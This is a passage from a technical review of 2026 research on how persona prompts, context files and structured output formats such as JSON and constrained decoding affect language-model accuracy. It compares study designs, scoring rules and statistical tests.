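The set-up had other problems. Some jobs hung and had to be restarted, and some containers (the isolated environments in which the agents ran) may have kept software that earlier agents had installed. Such details can affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap in scores between the most and least generous computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents. The 10-point loss is useful evidence about agents on a fixed budget,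 but it does not show that the profile made Gemini worse at bioinformatics.

Studies also find little benefit from the long files of instructions that programmers often put in their projects for coding agents to read. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no improvement in correctness on three Python projects, though the data ruled out only gains larger than 10 to 15 points. According to Kassis, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with four coding agents, found no general gain and higher costs. Kassis also cites evidence that instructions for a specific kind of task do help, so broad profiles may help little because only a small part of them is relevant to any one question.

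### Open-ended questions

Two studies from 2026 found that personas substantially changed how thorough models' advice was and how clear their explanations were, which an answer key cannot measure.

For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, already an old model, answered each question with no role, with the role of a general expert in the field, and with roles chosen from the 38 by two different methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them. Of the two methods, having another model pick the role from a shortlist worked better.

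| Quality | No role | General expert | Role picked from a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average score combines a gain in depth with a loss in clarity. The shortlisted role did slightly better than no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (an average of 4.40 against 4.38). It did worse on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (4.32 against 4.44). Answers with a chosen role were also much longer, which may have inflated their scores for depth.

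*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role. The researchers wrote two versions of each request, identical except for a phrase such as "as a data scientist". They added one to three rules to both versions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. Qwen3.5-397B judged the content using checklists, and the researchers converted the results to scores from 1 to 5.

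| Model | Change in expert depth | Rules followed without a persona | Rules followed with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | 80.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | 80.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | 89.0% | 58.9% |
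| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | 74.9% | 58.0% |

Expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models, while strict rule-following fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight. One request was for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added an explanation that contained four commas.

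The fall in rule-following is better supported than the gain in depth, because a program checked the rules and adjusting for length made almost no difference. Length explains part of the gain in depth, which shrank from 0.97 to 0.46 among the Qwen models' answers when Ji and colleagues compared only pairs of similar length. They also had four judge models score the same 200 pairs. All four scored the persona answers higher for depth, though Claude Opus 4.8 scored them only slightly higher. Some judges scored the persona answers higher for correctness, and others scored them lower.

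A persona can therefore change a response greatly without changing the model's accuracy on questions with fixed answers. The open-ended studies cannot establish this alone, because neither had an answer key for its main tasks. The best evidence is from Kassis, where the same model's reasoning was more than twice as long with a profile but its answers were no more accurate. The profiles might still improve the design of an experiment or the checks in an analysis, which that study did not measure.

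Weaker rule-following could also lower a benchmark score directly. Personas led models to omit fixed closing phrases, and if a model similarly omits a required ending such as "Answer: B", the program may be unable to read its answer. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the matched profile caused no more of these failures than the minimal prompt. On Humanity's Last Exam, the program could not read 1.8% of the model's replies under each prompt, and on the other eight benchmarks the figure was 0.1% or less for both.

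## Experiments that compare free text with JSON and other formats

Programs that call a language model often need its reply in a format they can parse, such as JSON, XML or YAML. Some experiments found that requiring such a format lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks by 30 percentage points or more, while others found no effect. Much of the disagreement arises because prompts that ask for JSON can differ greatly in what the model has to write and in what order.

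### Three degrees of restriction

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, compared free text with three ways of getting a structured answer. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting in which the provider's software makes the model produce valid JSON. Tam and colleagues assumed that it works by constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. A looser method was to ask in the prompt for JSON, XML or YAML with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The loosest was to let the model answer in ordinary language and have it convert the answer to the structured format in a second step.

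The five main models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All were small or cheap, and newer models have since superseded them. Three tasks tested reasoning: GSM8K, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking shuffled objects. Four tasks tested classification, such as choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. The researchers averaged each score over several wordings of the prompt and used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers.

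| Task | Model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
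| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

Converting the answer afterwards gave nearly the same scores as free text for most models, since both start from the same reply. Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats hinder reasoning but help classification, perhaps because they narrow the possible answers. However, JSON did not help on every classification task. Asking for it changed every model's score by less than 3 points when the task was to sort financial texts into five categories, and lowered Llama's score from 65.3% to 39.5% on a task about stereotypes.

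Other results in the paper suggest that JSON notation was not the main problem. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 49.3% on GSM8K in JSON but 73.9% in YAML with the same two fields. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.7% and Claude 3 Haiku 87.0%, close to their scores in free text. Naming the fields lowered Claude's score to 23.4%, but 60% of those replies had parsing errors.

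### Answers that come before the reasoning

GPT-3.5-turbo's score on the last-letter task collapsed in JSON mode because the model put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply.

Take the names Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen, whose last letters spell "nrdn". A model could write either of these objects:

- {"reason": "Ian ends in n, Peter in r, Bernard in d, Stephen in n", "answer": "nrdn"}
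- {"answer": "nrdn", "reason": "Ian ends in n, Peter in r, Bernard in d, Stephen in n"}

A program that reads JSON treats the two objects as equivalent because field order carries no meaning. The order is crucial for the model, though, because it writes from left to right. In the first object, the model has already written the four letters when it reaches the answer, so it only has to copy them. In the second, it must work out all four letters before writing any of them, and the reasoning it writes afterwards can only justify the answer.

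A schema that puts the answer before the reasoning is therefore much like an instruction to reply with only the answer. Tam and colleagues blame this order for the large drops in scores on reasoning tasks in JSON mode generally. The order should matter less for classification, where a model can often choose a label without writing out steps.

They also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer setting that guarantees the output follows a given schema. With this setting, it scored 91.7% on GSM8K (94.6% in free text), 81.8% on shuffled objects (82.9% in free text), and 86.1% on last letters (83.1% in free text). All three differences are smaller than the variation across prompt wordings in free text.

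### The reply from .txt

Will Kurt replied to the study in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. He argued that the study had compared different prompts and relied heavily on a second model to read the free-text answers, and that structured generation improves performance.

The objection about prompts is correct and important. Kurt found a recorded JSON-mode prompt for Llama that included the instruction "You must use the tool" but never mentioned JSON, the fields or any particular tool. The recorded prompt may not show everything the model received, because software can pass a tool's description separately. The reversed fields are further evidence that the conditions differed in more than notation.

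His objection to the answer parser is weaker. He took Llama's recorded free-text replies to the last-letter task and extracted the answers in three ways. A strict text pattern gave 35% accuracy, Claude gave 57%, and a set of looser patterns, which he wrote after reading the replies that the strict one had missed, gave 61%. The choice of parser clearly matters, but using Claude did not inflate the free-text score in this sample, because the looser patterns gave a slightly higher one.

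Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

These figures do not show that JSON beats free text. On the last-letter task, the only one whose set-up the post describes, the model received the same JSON prompt in both columns, with and without software enforcing the format. A free-text prompt without enforcement scored 66%. But Kurt's JSON prompt also described the model as an expert in word puzzles and used a different layout, so comparing 66% with 77% breaks his own rule that prompts should match. He had also replaced the original worked example, which used two names, with one that used four.

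The gain from 73% to 77% is also small, at about six questions out of 150. By McNemar's test, a net gain of six is significant at the 5% level only if no answer changed from right to wrong. If seven answers improved and one got worse, the p-value is already 7%.

Kurt was therefore right that the 2024 study did not isolate the effect of a format, but his rerun did not show that formats are harmless. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a larger retest with matched prompts, supports his position on enforcing a format, though small models still often reasoned better in free text than in JSON.

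### A control that asks for the same content in prose

A prompt that specifies an output format usually includes other instructions too. It may tell the model to restate the problem, list the known values and check the result, and any of these could change accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, June 2026) controls for this with a detailed-prose prompt, which asks for nearly the same content as the JSON prompt but in ordinary text under headings.

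| Condition | Length of prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 82 characters | Think step by step, then give the answer |
| Detailed prose | 1,280 characters | Restate, classify, plan, solve and check under set headings |
| JSON | 1,774 characters | Much the same content in nested fields, with no text outside them |
| XML | 1,625 characters | The same fields in XML |

The four main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fan tested them on 100 questions each from GSM8K, MATH-Hard (the hardest level of a set of competition problems), and two tasks from BIG-bench Hard, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. The fifth benchmark was 300 MMLU-Pro questions in law, physics and philosophy.

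On GSM8K, no format changed any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. JSON changed scores by −4 to +2 points, and GPT-4o-mini scored 87% with XML, down from 95% in free text. The models all scored at least 90% in free text, and with only 100 questions the test could easily miss a moderate loss.

On MATH-Hard, the models differed enormously. These figures are mostly averages over three runs:

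| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score fell by 36.2 points with JSON, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 28.0. With detailed prose, both scores fell by about 8 or 9 points, so most of the loss appeared only when the prompt also required JSON notation.

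### Replies that ran out of tokens

Haiku's loss was mostly a matter of space. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit before they were complete. Of those 49 replies, 45 were wrong. Raising the limit removed most of the loss:

| Condition | Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
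| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored higher in JSON than it had with the detailed-prose prompt. Notation might therefore have little or no effect on this model's score if JSON and prose were both tested at that limit.

Scoring may have contributed to the loss even though Fan reports no parse failures. If the program can't find a final answer, it takes the last number in the reply. A solution that stops halfway usually contains some number, so it counts as wrong instead of unreadable. The final answer is the last field in the JSON form, so a reply that runs out of tokens never reaches it.

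Reasoning models can also be cut off while they are still thinking. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes an implausibly low early score of 27.2% for a Qwen model to this truncation.

Truncation does not explain GPT-4o-mini's drop in score. None of its replies reached the length limit, and quadrupling that limit raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. This is Fan's best evidence that a complicated format can interfere with reasoning directly.

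### Spare capacity as an explanation

Fan theorizes that reasoning and formatting share a model's limited capacity for generating text. A model with capacity to spare could keep track of brackets, field names and quotation marks while it solves the problem, but a model near its limit would make more mistakes.

The wider results partly fit this. Sonnet was about as accurate with JSON as without it on all five benchmarks, while GPT-4o-mini lost 8 points on logical deduction, 24 on shuffled objects and 19 on MMLU-Pro. In a regression across four models and four benchmarks, the penalty was also larger for models that did worse on the other benchmarks. But Haiku, which lost so much on MATH-Hard, gained 2 points on MMLU-Pro. It gained 15 points in law, where the form made it consider each option, and lost 13 in physics.

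Capacity is hard to measure independently of the losses it is supposed to explain. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate on MATH-Hard in free text, so their accuracy would not have predicted which one would lose more. GPT-4o started with a lower score than GPT-4o-mini but lost less than half as much. Fan suggests counting the tokens a model needs. On problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Token count predicts truncation well, but it does not show that formatting and reasoning compete inside the model.

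An experiment with simpler formats is more informative. Fan kept the MATH-Hard problems the same and varied the size of the JSON form:

| Model | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Approach, steps, answer | Full form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
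| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A short JSON object with a reasoning field followed by an answer field did not visibly lower any of the four models' scores. The large drops came from the full form, which requires more than a dozen kinds of entry. The answer-only form reduced GPT-4o's score to 17% because it had no place for working. The other three models scored far higher with it, probably because they wrote out their working despite the instruction to return only the JSON.

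When Fan later repeated the full-form condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's system and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if Sonnet had become worse at handling the heaviest format, for instance by writing longer replies that hit the token limit. The claim that strong models can use a heavy format without losing accuracy therefore needs a new test.

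### Formatting after the reasoning

Fan also tried a delayed format, prompting the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then put the solution into JSON. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, 54.3% when it filled in the full form while reasoning, and 89.0% in free text. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, 37.4% and 59.6%, respectively.

This prompt delayed the JSON and also made it much simpler than the full form. The simpler form could account for Haiku's whole recovery, since Haiku scored 86.0% with a form of similar size and no delay. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with that form, so reasoning first probably helped it. These comparisons are rough because the experiments ran at different times.

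The worst result came from forced function calling. In function calling, a developer describes a function and its parameters, and the model replies with values for them instead of ordinary text. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% on MATH-Hard in free text, 51% in the provider's JSON mode, 34% with the full form and 10% when Fan forced it to call a function. In that last case, the model filled in the function's arguments without first writing any reasoning, and its median reply had 328 tokens, compared with 752 in free text.

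When the model could choose whether to call the function, it called it on 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o, given the same choice, also scored 57%, but it usually wrote its reasoning and called the function in the same reply. Haiku scored 88% through Anthropic's interface, which allows text before a function call. Forcing a function call can therefore prevent reasoning, but function calling itself does not.

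### Opus 4.7 on competition mathematics

Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model at the time, on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy was 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. Fan presents this as evidence that output format can affect even frontier models.

The scores correspond to 128 correct answers with free text and 121 with JSON. The model answered 10 questions correctly only in free text and 3 only in JSON. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 9.2%, so the difference is not statistically significant.

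| Benchmark | Questions | Right only in free text | Right only in JSON | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 133 | 10 | 3 | 9.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 17 | 9 | 16.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics) | 500 | 41 | 40 | 100% |

Combining AIME and GPQA Diamond gives a split of 27 to 12 and a p-value of 2.4%, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results and labels it exploratory. Adding the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, raises the p-value to 17%. Fan argues for excluding these questions from the statistical test because the model got only 28.8% of them right in free text, too few for a format to make a difference. But 81 of the answers to these questions changed between right and wrong, almost equally in both directions.

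Opus 4.7 may lose about 5 points, or none at all. With extended thinking, the gap on AIME shrank to 2.3 points, which was also not significant. A smaller gap makes sense, since a model that has already thought has less left to work out while it fills in the form, but 133 problems are too few to confirm that extended thinking reduces the gap.

### Valid objects with wrong answers

A reply can fit a schema and still give the wrong answer. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured schema fit and correctness separately in very small models. In the main test, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion answered synthetic questions about arithmetic, strings, moving objects, logic and tool calls.

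Ray compared a prompt that asked for JSON with constrained decoding that allowed only a JSON object containing the answer.

| Measure | Requested JSON | Enforced answer-only JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Replies that fit the schema but were wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The first row shows a big improvement, but accuracy in arithmetic fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. The enforced schema had no reasoning field, so at least part of the loss probably occurred because the model couldn't write out steps.

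Not every model matched the average: the two Qwen models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points, but SmolLM2 gained about 6 because it had done badly when left to produce JSON unaided. Ray's "constraint tax" counts gains as zero, so it can only show harm. The share of answers that were both correct and usable by a program fell less than accuracy did, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many correct answers in the requested JSON were in malformed objects.

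In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema under both methods, but enforcement lowered the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. For one request for a 30-minute meeting, the model entered 180 minutes.

Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration, which the model just had to copy from the prompt, so these were not failures of reasoning. Because the errors were so concentrated in one numerical field, they seem more likely to be a quirk of this model, schema and decoder than a sign that structured output generally lowers accuracy.

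A smaller study of four models, with 20 questions per type of task, also found that allowing some reasoning helped. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a field for a rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer.

### No detectable effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by contrast, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and found no causal effect of JSON, XML or YAML in 43 of 48 scenarios.

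Yuan and colleagues used prompts that were better matched than those used in 2024. The free-text version asked for reasoning steps and then an answer, and the structured versions had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. They used eight datasets, including GSM8K, last letters, shuffled objects, credit decisions and computer code. They repeated each comparison under several system prompts that gave the model a role, such as a chef or a detective. They used McNemar's test to compare each format with free text under each role, then combined the p-values.

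The figure of 48 counts each of the 24 combinations of dataset and format twice, once at a significance level of 5% and once at 10%. Format had a significant effect in two combinations at 5% and three at 10%. If format never mattered, 24 independent tests would still produce one or two significant results at 5% and two or three at 10%, so the five exceptions are about what chance would produce. One of the effects was a gain, with YAML raising the last-letter score from 94.0% to 97.7%.

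But some of the tests were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. On one dataset of only 40 questions, JSON raised the score from 25% to 33%, yet the study classified format and accuracy as independent. GSM8K had 200 questions, and GPT-4o was already right on about 95% of them. The results are more convincing for the two credit datasets, which had 1,782 items each. No format changed accuracy on either by more than 2 percentage points.

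Other models' scores varied more. On shuffled objects, GPT-4.1's score fell from 98.5% to 85.9% with JSON and to 93.4% with YAML. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 98.8% in free text and 100% in all three formats on the same task. On GSM8K, JSON lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.1% to 60.3%, counting only questions for which the model produced valid JSON every time.

### What separates the null results from the large losses

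The most extreme differences come from whether the model can reason before it answers. GPT-4o scored 58.7% on MATH-Hard with a reasoning field before the answer and 17.0% with the answer alone. Yuan and colleagues used almost the same format as the one with the reasoning field, so their null results for GPT-4o agree with Fan's. When they tested function calling with a reasoning parameter before the answer, GPT-4o scored 96.0% on GSM8K, compared with 95.4% in free text. The near-zero scores in JSON mode in 2024 and the 10% under forced function calling both came from models that had to answer with little or no prior reasoning.

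A form that asks for units, pitfalls and alternative methods makes replies longer, so a token limit that is ample for free text may cut them off. The risk is greater on harder problems, which need longer solutions. This helps explain why the same form left Haiku's score on GSM8K unchanged but greatly lowered its score on MATH-Hard.

The size of the loss also depends on the model. Most of the large losses occur in small and older models, and *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found little or no loss in most recent closed models. Reasoning models also have a thinking phase before the required format begins.

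These factors do not explain every result. Llama 3.1 8B lost 24 points on easy problems with a short form that put the reasoning first, but lost nothing with the same fields in XML. GPT-4.1 lost almost 13 points on a task where the older GPT-4o lost fewer than 3. A format that doesn't hurt one model's score may therefore lower another's, even when the form is short and leaves room to reason.

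## Ablations that separate asking for a format from enforcing it

An evaluator who needs JSON can ask for it in the prompt, enforce it with constrained decoding, or do both. An ablation removes one part of a set-up to measure how much that part contributes, which here means running the same prompt with and without enforcement. Three studies from 2026 did this. One concluded that most of the loss in score comes from the request, another that most of it comes from constrained decoding, and the third that enforcement usually helps.

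### How constrained decoding works

Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the required format. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking), rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and draws a token from them:

new probability of allowed token i = p_i / Z, where Z = Σ_j p_j over all allowed tokens

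Suppose the format requires a whole number, and the model has just opened the answer field.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| "4" | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| "5" | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Here Z is 0.5, so each allowed probability doubles, and "4" remains 1.5 times as likely as "5".

The software checks only whether a token can be part of some valid reply, not how likely the model is to finish the reply in a valid way. Suppose that on another question, where the format still allows only whole numbers, the first token is "4" with a probability of 60% and "5" with a probability of 40%. After "4", the model adds ".5" 90% of the time and closes the field 10% of the time. After "5", those percentages are reversed.

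| Answer | No constraint | Masking at each step | Sampling whole valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| 4.5 | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The last column preserves the model's original odds of 6 to 36 between complete replies. Masking at each step makes 4 the most common answer, although the model would rarely have given it on its own. A program could produce the last column by discarding invalid replies and trying again, but this takes too long when valid replies are rare, so researchers have developed several approximations.

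Masking can also help. If the correct answer is 5, it raises the chance of a correct reply from 36% to 40%. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking never makes the correct answer less likely if the format permits that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before it stay the same. This is because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and masking divides each of these by a Z of at most 1. But if the correct answer is 4.5, the format forbids it and its probability falls to zero. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes inside a JSON field, because masking can change that reasoning for better or worse.

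### Ten models and four formats

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee and colleagues tested six open models and four closed ones with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Every format had a part for the reasoning followed by a part for the answer. The reasoning benchmarks were MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and 500 multiple-choice puzzles from ZebraLogic, in which the model must use a list of clues to work out which attributes belong together. In the main comparison, thinking was turned off and replies were limited to 8,192 tokens.

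A correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format. On MATH-500, the scoring program had often missed correct answers in structured replies, so the researchers replaced it with a model that compared each answer with the correct one. This change alone reduced the average loss on that benchmark from 10.1 to 6.6 percentage points.

The changes below are averages over the three benchmarks and the available formats, in points relative to free text.

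| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
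| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues ran McNemar's test on 144 combinations of open model, benchmark, format and enforcement. The difference was significant in 76, and 72 of those were losses. If formats had no effect, about seven would be significant, with gains and losses equally common. The combinations are not independent, since eight comparisons share each set of free-text answers, but this is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. MATH-500 had 40 of the significant losses and GPQA Diamond had only six, partly because it has just 198 questions.

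The three newer closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt only requested a format. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok gained 1 to 14 points on ZebraLogic in all four formats. For each model, the researchers read 100 puzzles that it had solved only in a structured format, and found that most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors. The reasoning field may have made these models work through the clues more carefully.

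Lee and colleagues also tested models on 500 writing tasks, with a model as judge. Asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores of five models by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before judging barely changed the scores, so the markup's effect on the judge probably doesn't explain the drop.

### The same prompt with and without enforcement

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it in the decoder by running the same prompt on the open models with enforcement off and on. The prompt contained the task, the formal grammar and two worked examples. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, benchmark and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone and three with enforcement alone.

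Enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, averaged over all the prompts that asked for a format. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format without enforcement, and 55.7% with enforcement. Much of the loss therefore occurred without enforcement, even though nearly half of those replies didn't follow the format.

Some decoder effects are larger than the 1.6-point average. With JSON on MATH-500, averaged over three versions of the prompt, the request lowered the six open models' scores by 6.6 points, and enforcement lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3-3B's score fell by 11.9 points with the request alone and by 22.8 with enforcement. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4-nano, whose MATH-500 score fell by 59.4 points when XML was enforced, compared with 2.7 when it was only requested. Its replies became much shorter, and it filled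 the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not have this effect, so the researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model for enforced JSON but not for other enforced formats.

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the request matters more is therefore right for the average of their open models, but it may not hold for a particular model and format.

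### Two studies with different answers

*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book about running and evaluating open models, attributes the harm to the decoder instead. It reports an experiment in which three models answered 200 GSM8K questions with five random seeds and thinking disabled.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
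| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Only Llama's result is strong evidence that enforcing the format during decoding greatly lowers scores. Qwen's score fell by two or three questions out of 200, and the book calls the enforced result for gpt-oss noisy. The gains from requesting JSON might come from answers being easier to extract. Elsewhere in the book, three ways of extracting answers from the same Qwen3-8B replies gave GSM8K scores from 54.6% to 90.4%.

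In the third study, *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters (an eleventh model only extracted answers). They compared enforced and requested formats under the same prompts on GSM8K, competition problems, and joining the last letters of four or eight names. Enforcement nearly always raised accuracy and never clearly lowered it.

Their scoring was strict, however. A correct answer counted only if the reply was exactly in the required format, and a JSON object inside a Markdown code block was a failure. Dividing the share of correct replies by the share of readable ones shows how much this matters on GSM8K:

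| Model | Readable when requested | Correct when requested | Correct among readable replies | Correct when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 72% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 62% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 91% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 93% | 91.9% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so enforcement seems to have made replies readable without changing how well the models solved the problems. The gain is still useful to anyone whose software needs valid JSON.

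Nguyen and colleagues also separated two kinds of constraint on the last-letter task. One enforced only the JSON structure and accepted any text as the answer. Qwen3-8B already followed the format, and its accuracy stayed at 75.6% under this constraint. The other also required an answer of exactly four letters, which raised accuracy to 79.6%. In one case, a model had listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint produced "oyaa". On a benchmark, this kind of constraint gives the model a hint about the answer.

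Some small models still did badly when they reasoned inside JSON. With JSON enforced, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on four names, compared with 71.3% when it reasoned in free text and a second model extracted the answer into JSON. Nguyen and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, attribute such gaps mainly to what the prompt asks for.

### Do the three studies conflict?

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

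| | Lee and colleagues | *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the comparison | 6 open, 3B to 32B | 3 open, 8B to 20B | 10 open, 1.7B to 27B |
| Reasoning tasks | MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, ZebraLogic | 200 GSM8K questions | GSM8K, last letters, AIME 2026 |
| JSON fields | reasoning, then answer | not specified | reasoning, then answer |
| Enforcement software | llguidance, in vLLM | grammar engine in vLLM 0.23 | Litelines, built on Outlines |
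| Correct answer in a broken format | right | not specified | wrong |

The scoring rule alone can reverse the apparent effect of enforcing a format. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems in free text and 70% in JSON. Suppose also that it produces JSON half the time when asked and every time when the format is enforced.

| Scoring | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
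| Lenient | 75% | 70% | −5 points |
| Strict | 35% | 70% | +35 points |

The model's replies are the same in both rows. Under lenient scoring, asking for JSON seems to lower scores only slightly when the model often ignores the request, and the loss from actually writing JSON seems to come from enforcement. Under strict scoring, enforcement raises scores by fixing the format of replies that already contained the right answer. This difference in scoring explains most of the disagreement between Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues.

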